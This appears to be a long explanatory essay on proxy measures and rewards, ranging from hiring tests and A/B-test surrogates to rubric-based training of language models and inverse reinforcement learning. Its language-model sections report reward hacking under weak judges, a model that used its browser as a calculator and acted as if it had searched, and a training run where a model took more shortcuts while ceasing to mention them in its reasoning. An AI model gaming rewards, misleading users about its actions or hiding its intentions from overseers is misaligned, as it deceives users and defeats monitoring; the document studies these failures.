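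Comparing staff with applicants doesn't solve this. Suppose that 90% of a firm's engineers are men, that 70% of applicants are men, and that men and women do the job equally well. A program trained to tell staff from applicants will multiply a man's odds of being classed as staff by 90/70 = 1.29 and a woman's by 10/30 = 0.33. Dividing by the base rate removed the error in Reep's football statistics, but here it isolates the old hiring preference, because that preference is the difference between the two groups.

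The company pymetrics compared a client's successful employees with a large pool of other people. Both groups played computer games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. A program identified what distinguished the employees from the pool and scored applicants on that basis. Before using a scoring model, pymetrics checked that it met the American "four-fifths" guideline, under which the pass rate of each sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

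Christo Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University audited pymetrics's code with funding from the company, and published the results in 2021 with four of its employees as co-authors. They found that the fairness check worked as the company described. They did not test whether people with the chosen traits did the job better. Passing the four-fifths check doesn't show that they did, because a program that picked applicants at random would also pass.

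Recent rules have mostly focused on discrimination too. California's regulations on automated hiring have applied since October 2025 and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell people when they use it. Under American employment law, an employer may have to show that a test relates to the job, but generally only if the test disadvantages a protected group. An employer that selects for a useless trait may therefore never face a legal challenge if the trait affects every group equally.

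To test the trait itself, an employer would have to hire some applicants regardless of their scores and see how they did. Few employers want to do that, but technology companies routinely run similar experiments on their products.

### Predicting years from weeks

A streaming service wants subscribers who stay for years, but it can't wait years to find out whether a new home page helps. So it shows the new page to a random group of users for a few weeks, compares them with everyone else, and judges the page by a short-term metric such as hours watched. The metric is a proxy reward for the long-term goal, which the industry calls the *north star*.

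The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a way to combine many short-term metrics into one prediction, called the *surrogate index*:

1. Take past users whose long-term outcome Y is already known, and train a model to predict Y from their short-term metrics S and background X. The prediction is μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].
2. Run the new experiment for a few weeks and record S for everyone in it.
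3. Average μ over the users who got the change and subtract the average over those who didn't.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this method. First, whether a user gets the change must be as good as random once X is known. Second, the change must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term metrics. This is Prentice's criterion, which the heart drugs failed. Third, the relationship between the short-term metrics and the long-term outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the old records.

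The method has done well in some real tests. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used it to decide which newspaper subscribers should get a discount. After the first month, its estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. The short-term data were useful for predicting long-term revenue, but choosing subscribers to maximise revenue over the first one to six months didn't detectably beat what the newspaper had already been doing.

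*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data at Netflix with effects measured after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This figure overstates how well the predictions work, because many product changes have no clear effect and the two methods easily agree on those. The 14-day predictions identified between 65% and 79% of the changes that would have been approved based on the 63-day results. The paper concludes that using the predictions is still worthwhile, because shorter tests let a company try more ideas.

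### Comparing experiments instead of users

The first step of the surrogate index compares users with one another, so a correlation caused by a confounder can look like an effect. Suppose that across users, each extra hour of viewing a week goes with a 4-point higher chance of staying for a year, mostly because people who love films both watch more and stay. If a new autoplay feature adds half an hour a week, the index predicts a gain of 2 points, which is likely too high because autoplay doesn't make anyone love films. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such confounding leads to overestimates and can even hide a case where engagement rises and retention falls.

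A company with hundreds of old experiments can do better by treating each one as a data point and checking whether the changes that raised viewing most also raised retention most. If past changes raised retention by only 1 point for each hour of viewing they added, autoplay's extra half hour probably raises it by half a point. This method comes close to Baker's test of a good measure because it compares the effects of changes instead of levels of viewing and retention.

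The two groups in an experiment always differ slightly by chance, and when the effects are small, these differences can make a bad proxy look good. A group that happens to contain more film lovers, for example, will both click more and stay longer. Suppose changes that win clicks tend to lose subscribers, so the true effects on clicks and retention have a covariance of −0.5 across experiments, but the chance differences add +2. The analyst will measure +1.5 and conclude that clicks are a good proxy. Adding more experiments of the same size won't help. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) deals with this by splitting each experiment's users. In the simplest version, the analyst measures the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. The chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so the covariance averages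 −0.5 again.

Tripuraneni and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, use such a record to build the best weighted sum of metrics. They look for the sum whose measured effect in the next experiment will correlate most strongly with the true effect on the north star. A metric can fail at this because its true effects have little to do with the north star, or because it is too noisy to measure. The best weights are proportional to

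w = (Λ + Ξ)⁻¹ λ

where λ lists how the true effects on each metric vary with those on the north star, Λ holds the variances and covariances of the true effects on the metrics, and Ξ holds those of the noise in the next experiment. The method estimates λ and Λ from past experiments, after removing the noise in them.

For example, suppose true effects on retention have a correlation of 0.9 with true effects on days visited and 0.5 with true effects on clicks, and that true effects on days visited and clicks have a correlation of 0.45 with each other. In a small experiment, the variance of the noise is four times the variance of the true effects for days visited, but only a tenth of it for clicks. The table shows how strongly each measured effect correlates with the true effect on retention.

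| Size of experiment | Days visited alone | Clicks alone | Best mix | Share of weight on days visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 27% |
| Ten times larger | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 70% |

So the right weights depend on both the metrics and the number of users the next experiment will have. When Tripuraneni and colleagues tried the method on past experiments from a large recommendation system, their combined metrics compared favourably with several simpler choices.

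The method assumes that the next change will resemble past ones. Those past changes serve as the reference policy here, and most came from teams that weren't trying to raise this sum. Once a company judges its teams by the sum, they will look for changes that raise it, including some that do nothing for retention. The company therefore still needs to run some experiments large enough, or long enough, to measure the north star itself. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives how much weight to give the proxy and the north star in such an experiment. The proxy gets more weight when its effects have moved closely with the north star's in the past. If the proxy is excellent and large experiments are expensive, the company should run more experiments and make them smaller.

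## What happens when language models are rewarded for the traits of good answers?

Language models rewarded for the traits of good answers show more and more of those traits, and their answers usually improve for a while and then stop improving or get worse. Developers have to score far more answers during training than people could read. A program can check the result of a sum or a piece of code, but medical advice has no answer key, so developers score the traits that good advice tends to have.

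One way to reward the traits of good answers is to use a reward model, which learns whatever features predict people's choices between answers. The other is to write a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria, and have a judge model score each answer against it. A designer can read a rubric and dispute its criteria, which is hard to do with a reward model.

### Long answers

Length was the first trait to cause widespread trouble. People comparing two answers often prefer the longer one. Reward models learned this preference, and the language models trained with them became wordy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a score for length alone and still got most of the measured improvement from the usual training.

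The measurements also favored longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) compared a version of GPT-4 with its own ordinary answers on a popular test that used a language model as the judge. The model won 23% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64% when asked for detail. They then adjusted the test's scores for length.

Some developers now report the length of a model's answers alongside their quality. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. GPT-5.4's answers were 24% longer than GPT-5.2's and scored slightly lower, 62.6% against 63.3%. But correcting for length only deals with a trait that somebody has already noticed.

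### How a rubric becomes a score

For each question, the rubric lists criteria with weights. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The judge decides whether each criterion k holds, so gₖ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

where Σ₊ runs over the positive criteria, Σ₋ over the negative ones and the last sum over all of them. R is therefore the share of the available weight that the answer earned, by including what it should and leaving out what it shouldn't.

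Suppose someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle. The rubric gives 5 for advising rest, 4 for explaining when to see a doctor, 2 for mentioning ice, and −9 for telling the person to run on it. A short, accurate answer that omits ice scores (5 + 4 + 9) / 20 = 0.9, where the 9 is for not telling the person to run. An answer that covers all three and adds a page of false claims about ligaments scores 1.0, because no criterion penalizes them.

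In training, the model writes several answers to the same question. A common method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If all the answers mention rest and only one mentions ice, the model learns to mention ice.

Many rubrics come directly from good answers. RubricHub, a large collection used in several recent experiments, generates its criteria automatically from reference answers. The parent who listed what the top pupils had in common used the same method.

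### When the judge is wrong

A rising rubric score can mean that answers are improving, that the judge is making mistakes, or that the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a study at Scale AI to separate these explanations. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. Each run used either a weak, cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's scores came from the change of judge.

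Under the weak judge, the training score kept rising, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. To see what the model was learning, the researchers checked every 25 steps which criteria the judge had just started to credit, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. In medicine, the share of new credits that were wrong, weighted by the rubric, rose from 39% to 65%.

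| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrong share of new credits | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

The first two rows show why testing a judge before training is not enough. The weak medical judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria when it marked answers from the untrained model (the reference policy). But training reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers the judge wrongly credits, and by the end about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was undeserved.

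Larger learners, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, got higher scores from the panel, but the share of new credits that were wrong again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics weren't used in training. The model trained under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained under the strong judge kept its gains to the end.

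The researchers also sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by type of mistake. In 36%, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them, such as giving a dose without its timing. In 35%, the answer only implied what the criterion required. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so the strong judge seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

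### Knowing when to stop

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that needs no judge at all:

1. Show the model a question together with its rubric, and have it write ten answers.
2. Calculate how probable the model would find those answers if it had seen only the question.
3. Subtract the probability it gives them when it can see the rubric, using logarithms and averaging per token (roughly, per word).

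The result is normally below zero because the answers suit the rubric. It moves closer to zero as the model learns to write good answers without being shown the criteria. Within each run, the correlation between the result and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the training score gave no sign of this peak and was still at or near its highest when training ended.

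A side result raises the question of how much the training helped. When the untrained model was given the medical rubric as instructions, the panel scored its answers at 0.75. No trained version came close to that score without seeing the rubric. Apparently the model could already meet many of the rubric's criteria but didn't know what they were.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it has, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubrics themselves. They had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained under the strong judge with answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

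The panel also scored individual qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In science, overall quality fell by 1.65 points under the weak judge and 0.31 under the strong one, and the model trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of comparisons.

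The likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being true or avoiding something. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A designer can easily list what a good answer about ankles should mention, but not every false thing a bad one might say. Studying good answers will show the designer what to include, but the designer may never think of the errors, because good answers don't contain them.

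When the researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those with higher rubric scores made more false claims. Across all questions together, answers that met more criteria had no more false claims, or even fewer, because hard questions led to both lower scores and more errors. The same reversal occurred in the school where strong pupils skipped the easy exercises.

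A reasonable objection to the 78.4% is that the panel still applied a standard, though a different one, when it judged without a rubric. Its instructions were to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. Most patients would share that standard, however. The larger gaps in the evidence are that no people judged the whole answers and that the researchers ran each set-up only once. They also didn't rebalance the criteria and train again, so the explanation based on "contains" criteria rests on correlations.

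### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. This was meant to discourage the model from learning to the test, much as schools do by not telling pupils which topics will come up. They scored all the answers to a question on the same shortened rubric so that the scores would be comparable. The change needs one line of code and no extra calls to the judge.

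The aim was to prevent shortcuts that work on every question. Many rubrics contain stock criteria such as "well-organized", and a model can satisfy them by opening each answer with neat bullet points, whatever the content. If such a criterion counts at every training step, each step reinforces the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with a cheap judge and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger judge that cost twenty times as much. In the ordinary medical run with the largest model, the strong judge's score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives the strong judge's scores for the largest model.

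| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were dropped and 16.4 points when half were. The gains were less consistent for smaller models, and 50% dropout didn't help the smallest one in medicine.

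The peaks matter more than the later averages for a developer who can choose when to stop training. Ordinary science training scored 67.5% at its best point, ten points above the later average with dropout. Stopping on time therefore helps more than dropout, but it requires the expensive judge or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found. Dropout is a useful safeguard for a developer who has neither.

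Removing criteria individually works badly when several of them overlap. If three criteria all cover clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and removing whole groups, which improved the strong judge's scores further. They are cautious about why dropout works. On average it leaves the direction of training unchanged and only adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

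Dropout also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. If the ankle rubric never penalises false claims, hiding half of its criteria at random won't penalise them either. Some developers add criteria against known tricks, which helps, but someone has to have seen the trick first.

### Goblins

The same things happen in products, though the public learns of them mainly from developers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in unusual detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. Mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

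The first clue was that most of the goblins appeared under one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The model's instructions for this personality, "Nerdy", were to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for sounding nerdy. To check whether the reward was responsible for the creature words, OpenAI's researchers compared answers to the same task with and without them. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward gave higher scores to the answers with creature words, though nobody had intended it to. A playful writer may well mention a goblin now and then, so the word was a trait of playful answers, and the model learned to produce that trait, which was very easy to do.

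The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of goblins also rose without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through reused answers. Some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and when developers used model-written answers as examples for further training, the model became even more likely to mention them. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

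OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples mentioning the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding assistant not to mention goblins. When a reward can change a model's behaviour outside the setting where it was applied, the designer has to check the behaviour there too.

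### Searching without searching

GPT-5.1 also developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator and behaving as if it had carried out a search, which misled users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking. It occurred at a higher rate than any other misaligned behaviour in the company's simulations of its models in use. The GPT-5.4 system card calls it "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

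The reported cause is a training reward that the model could earn through superficial use of its web tools, though OpenAI's 2026 accounts don't explain it. If that is right, a designer who wanted research might have rewarded opening a browser because well-researched answers usually involve it. The easiest way to earn that reward is to add two numbers in the browser. The bankers' token payment similarly satisfied a condition that was supposed to prove a real sale.

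Calculator hacking continued after GPT-5.1. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report 11 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 35 for GPT-5.4. They tried to forecast these rates by taking real conversations with an older model, removing its last reply and having the new model write another. A search through replies like these would have uncovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real working environment closely enough. A test with an imperfect copy of a tool may not accurately measure habits that depend on that tool.

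### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Penalising a trait of bad answers has the same weakness as rewarding a trait of good ones. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model is about to take a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem, the plan often appears in that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

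A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

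If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features, the model would have taken 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it took silently would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it openly discussed would have fallen from 89 to 80.

For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty in the original run made the model stop mentioning them, although this was a small run and not part of any product. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The mention of a shortcut is more useful as a warning, and it can only be a warning if the model isn't rewarded for leaving it out.

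### Do good reasoners' habits make them good?

Designers can also reward traits of a model's written reasoning. Models that solve hard problems tend to check their work, backtrack when they are stuck and think at length, so a designer could reward a weaker model for doing the same. Two studies from 2025 tested whether these habits help, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 5, 6 and 10 can make 50 as 10 × 6 − 5 × 2. Both models began badly and received the same reward for correct answers, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. The researchers set out to explain this gap.

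The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning:

- *Verification*: checking a result, such as working out the sum again.
- *Backtracking*: dropping an approach that isn't working.
- *Subgoal setting*: aiming for 60 first, as a step on the way to 50.
- *Backward chaining*: starting from the target and asking what could produce it.

Qwen already showed some of these habits before reinforcement learning, while Llama showed them much less. That is only a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways. To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers first trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.

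The examples might have helped by showing Llama correct solutions, or by getting it to write more. To test the first possibility, the researchers used examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers. Llama did about as well with these as with correct ones. To test the second, they used examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text, which didn't help. This is much better evidence than a list of what good reasoners have in common, because the researchers changed the trait itself and ruled out correctness and length as explanations.

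However, Llama learned the habits by imitation and was rewarded only for getting the right number. During the reward training, the model that had been given all four habits used verification and backtracking more and the other two less. The true objective determined which habits the model kept, which it could not have done if each habit had earned its own reward.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied ten models that had already learned to reason at length, using mathematics and science questions. Longer attempts were less accurate on the whole, and so were attempts that spent a larger share of their length reviewing earlier steps. They compared attempts at the same question, so the pattern couldn't have arisen just because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers.

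A better predictor was the *failed-step fraction*, the share of steps that belonged to lines of reasoning the model later abandoned. The smaller the fraction, the more likely the answer was to be right. This could still be a symptom, since a model that is struggling with a problem will make more false starts. The researchers therefore tried two interventions. In the first, they generated several attempts and used each measure in turn to pick one. Picking the attempt with the smallest failed-step fraction improved accuracy most, which shows that the measure is useful for choosing between finished attempts, but not that failed steps cause wrong answers. The second gave better evidence about cause. The researchers cut the abandoned branches out of partly finished reasoning and let the model continue. Its accuracy rose, so the failed attempts had apparently been misleading it even after it abandoned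 them.

The two studies' results are consistent if the value of more checking depends on how much a model already checks. Llama hardly checked, whereas Feng and colleagues' models checked constantly. Suppose a model gets 60 problems out of 100 right. A first check corrects 20 of the 40 mistakes and makes three correct answers wrong, which leaves 77 right. Most of the remaining mistakes are ones the first check missed, so a second check corrects only two and makes three more correct answers wrong, which leaves 76. If every check earned the same reward, the model would be rewarded as much for the second check, or even a tenth, as for the first.

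Rewarding a low failed-step fraction looks more promising, because answers did improve when Feng and colleagues removed failed steps. But they removed the steps directly, whereas a rewarded model would find its own way to lower the fraction. It could learn to make fewer bad starts, but it could also continue with a bad start rather than abandon it, or abandon it without writing anything down, much as the model in Google's run learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

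## Can the reward be inferred from expert behaviour instead?

A reward inferred from expert behaviour is often good enough for a learner to match the experts, but it seldom establishes what they want. The rewards discussed so far score what good performance looks like, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal that would make the experts' choices sensible. For example, a taxi driver who takes a long road to the airport in the morning and a short one at night probably wants to save time. A list of his traits would include often taking long roads, and a learner rewarded for that would take them even when they wasted time.

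### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who had worked out with Daishi Harada how to add rewards safely, set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the simplest case, the observer knows what the expert does in every situation s. A reward explains this behaviour if the expert's action is always at least as good as any other action a:

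Q(s, expert's action) ≥ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once and then behaving as the expert does. Usually, many rewards satisfy all these conditions.

Suppose a pupil chooses each evening between practice problems and television, and always practises. If an evening of practice is worth p to her and an evening of television is worth t, we can infer only that p ≥ t. Her behaviour fits p = 1 and t = 0, but it also fits p = 100 and t = 0, or p = −1 and t = −5, which would mean that she dislikes both but dislikes television more. It even fits p = 0 and t = 0, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every choice equally good and is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

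Potentials add to the ambiguity. Because adding one never changes which policy is best, an observer can't tell whether an expert's reward contains one.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the expert's behaviour scores furthest above the alternatives. If p and t must lie between −1 and 1, this gives p = 1 and t = −1. The method rules out setting both to zero, and a computer can find the answer efficiently. But it is only a rule of thumb, since a pupil who practises every evening may just slightly prefer practice.

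### Matching the expert's totals

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn from an expert without identifying the expert's true reward. They trained the learner to do about as well as the expert under every reward the expert might have. The designer lists features, each scored from 0 to 1, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights w are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The parent used the same kind of sum to pay her son, but here nobody has to choose the weights.

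Each policy π produces a certain amount of each feature over a run, with later amounts discounted as usual. If φ(s) lists the features of situation s, the expected totals are

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The value of a policy is w · μ(π), the sum of each total multiplied by its weight. Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

Suppose a top pupil spends 60% of each evening on practice problems and 20% on the violin. With γ = 0.9, an activity that fills every evening has a total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so her totals are (6, 2). The algorithm finds a way for the boy to match them:

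1. Start with any policy. Say he does neither activity, which gives (0, 0).
2. Find the weights, as an arrow of length 1 at most, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. These point in the direction (6, 2), so practice earns three times as much as the violin.
3. Train the boy on those weights. He practises all evening, which gives (10, 0).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is no more than a small number ε. The next weights reward only the violin, because the expert plays more than he has so far. He then plays all evening, which gives (0, 10).
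5. Mix the policies. Practising with probability 60%, playing with probability 20% and doing neither with probability 20% gives (6, 2) on average.

The proof that this is good enough is short. If the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E, then for any true weights

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ |w| × |μ(π) − μ_E| ≤ 1 × ε

The left side is the difference in value between the learner and the expert. The first step holds because multiplying two arrows in this way never gives more than the product of their lengths. The second holds because weights whose sizes add up to at most 1 form an arrow no longer than 1. If the boy ends at (5.5, 2.3), he is 0.58 away from the pupil's totals, so his value is within 0.58 of hers. For example, if the true weights are 0.7 for practice and −0.3 for the violin, his value is 3.16 and hers is 3.6.

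The boy still plays the violin but, unlike a boy paid by the hour, he stops at the expert's 20%. Matching rewards a trait only while the learner shows less of it than the expert. If the boy had started by playing every evening, at (0, 10), the first weights would have pointed in the direction (6, −8), and playing would have lowered his reward. The designer can therefore list doubtful traits fairly safely. They mainly increase the number of demonstrations needed.

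Leaving out a trait that matters is much worse. Suppose only problems the pupil can't yet do raise her mark, and she works on nothing else. The designer records how long she practises but not how hard the problems are. The boy can then match (6, 2) exactly by doing easy problems, but his true value will be 0 against her 6. The guarantee fails because the true reward is no longer a weighted sum of the recorded features. Abbeel and Ng showed that the loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss, but here the features miss the difference between useful and useless practice.

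Mixing policies can also have odd results, because in the original method the learner picks one policy at the start of a run and keeps to it. The boy would have a 20% chance of spending the whole year on the violin. His totals would match the pupil's on average, even though no single year of his would look like hers.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible, and they judged that the learner reproduced all five. Two of the styles involved collisions 6% of the time. In one the driver aimed at other cars, and in the other he stayed in the middle lane and ignored them. The inferred weight on collisions was the largest of the six reported for the first style but close to zero for the second, which had a large weight on the middle lane. A list of traits would have included the same collision rate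 for both. The inferred weights mostly made sense like this, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Allowing for mistakes

Many different policies can have the same totals, and real experts make mistakes, so often no sensible reward makes their behaviour exactly optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by considering every path an expert could have taken. They chose the probabilities that match the expert's totals but otherwise favour no path over another. When actions have predictable results, this gives

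P(path) = e^(reward of path) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all possible paths. Two equally good paths are equally likely. A path that is better by 1 is 2.7 times as likely, and one that is better by 3 is 20 times as likely. The method therefore assumes that experts err at random, and that they make large mistakes less often than small ones. Reward models make the same assumption about judges choosing between two answers.

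A reward of zero everywhere no longer explains all behaviour, because it would make all paths equally likely, and a driver who nearly always takes the same road isn't choosing at random. To find the weights, the program raises the weight of any feature the expert shows more of than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any feature the expert shows less of. It stops when the model's feature totals match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

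Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using features such as road types, speeds and turns. On 7,403 trips kept out of training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The fastest route shared 72.4%, and two earlier inverse methods fell in between. By 2022, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an extension for situations involving chance was the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

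### Can more observation settle the goal?

A pupil does maths problems every evening after dinner. She may want to understand mathematics, or she may want to avoid the washing-up, from which homework excuses her. A learner trained on either goal will practise as she does while it stays in the same household. If it moves to a house with a dishwasher, a learner trained to avoid the washing-up will stop practising, even if the pupil's goal was to understand mathematics. A learner can therefore match the expert's performance in one setting with the wrong goal, but it may need the right one to do well in a new setting.

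More observation of the same kind doesn't help. For experts who make random errors of the kind just described, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a perfectly known policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is how often the expert takes action a in situation s, λ measures how prone the expert is to errors, and s′ is the next situation. V can be any function of the situation, and every choice gives a reward that fits the expert's behaviour equally well. The last two terms add a potential of −V.

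Cao and colleagues also proved that observing the expert under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can recover the reward up to a constant. For example, suppose two children with the same tastes can each have a small treat now or a large one in two days. If a child with a discount factor of 0.9 per day waits, the large treat must be worth at least 1 / 0.81 = 1.23 times as much to her as the small one. If the other child, with a discount factor of 0.5, takes the small treat, the large one is worth at most 1 / 0.25 = 4 times as much. Knowing how often each child chose each treat would narrow this range further.

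In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied an observer who can choose the environments in which the expert acts. By choosing a series of environments well, the observer can determine the reward, except for differences, such as its scale, that don't affect behaviour. In the example, this means watching the pupil on an evening when the family eats out. This is harder with real experts because nobody can ask a football league to change its rules for a season, and the players might not be experts under the new rules.

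### Wrong assumptions about the expert

These results also assume that the observer knows how the expert turns goals into choices. Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the true relationship between what people want and what they do is too complex for a simple model to capture fully.

Suppose a pupil cares a great deal about her exam but keeps putting off revision until the last night. An observer who assumes that she plans well will conclude that she dislikes early revision more than she values good marks. Allowing for random errors won't correct this, because she makes the same mistake every evening. A learner trained on the inferred reward will put off revision on purpose, and more practice will only make the learner better at putting it off.

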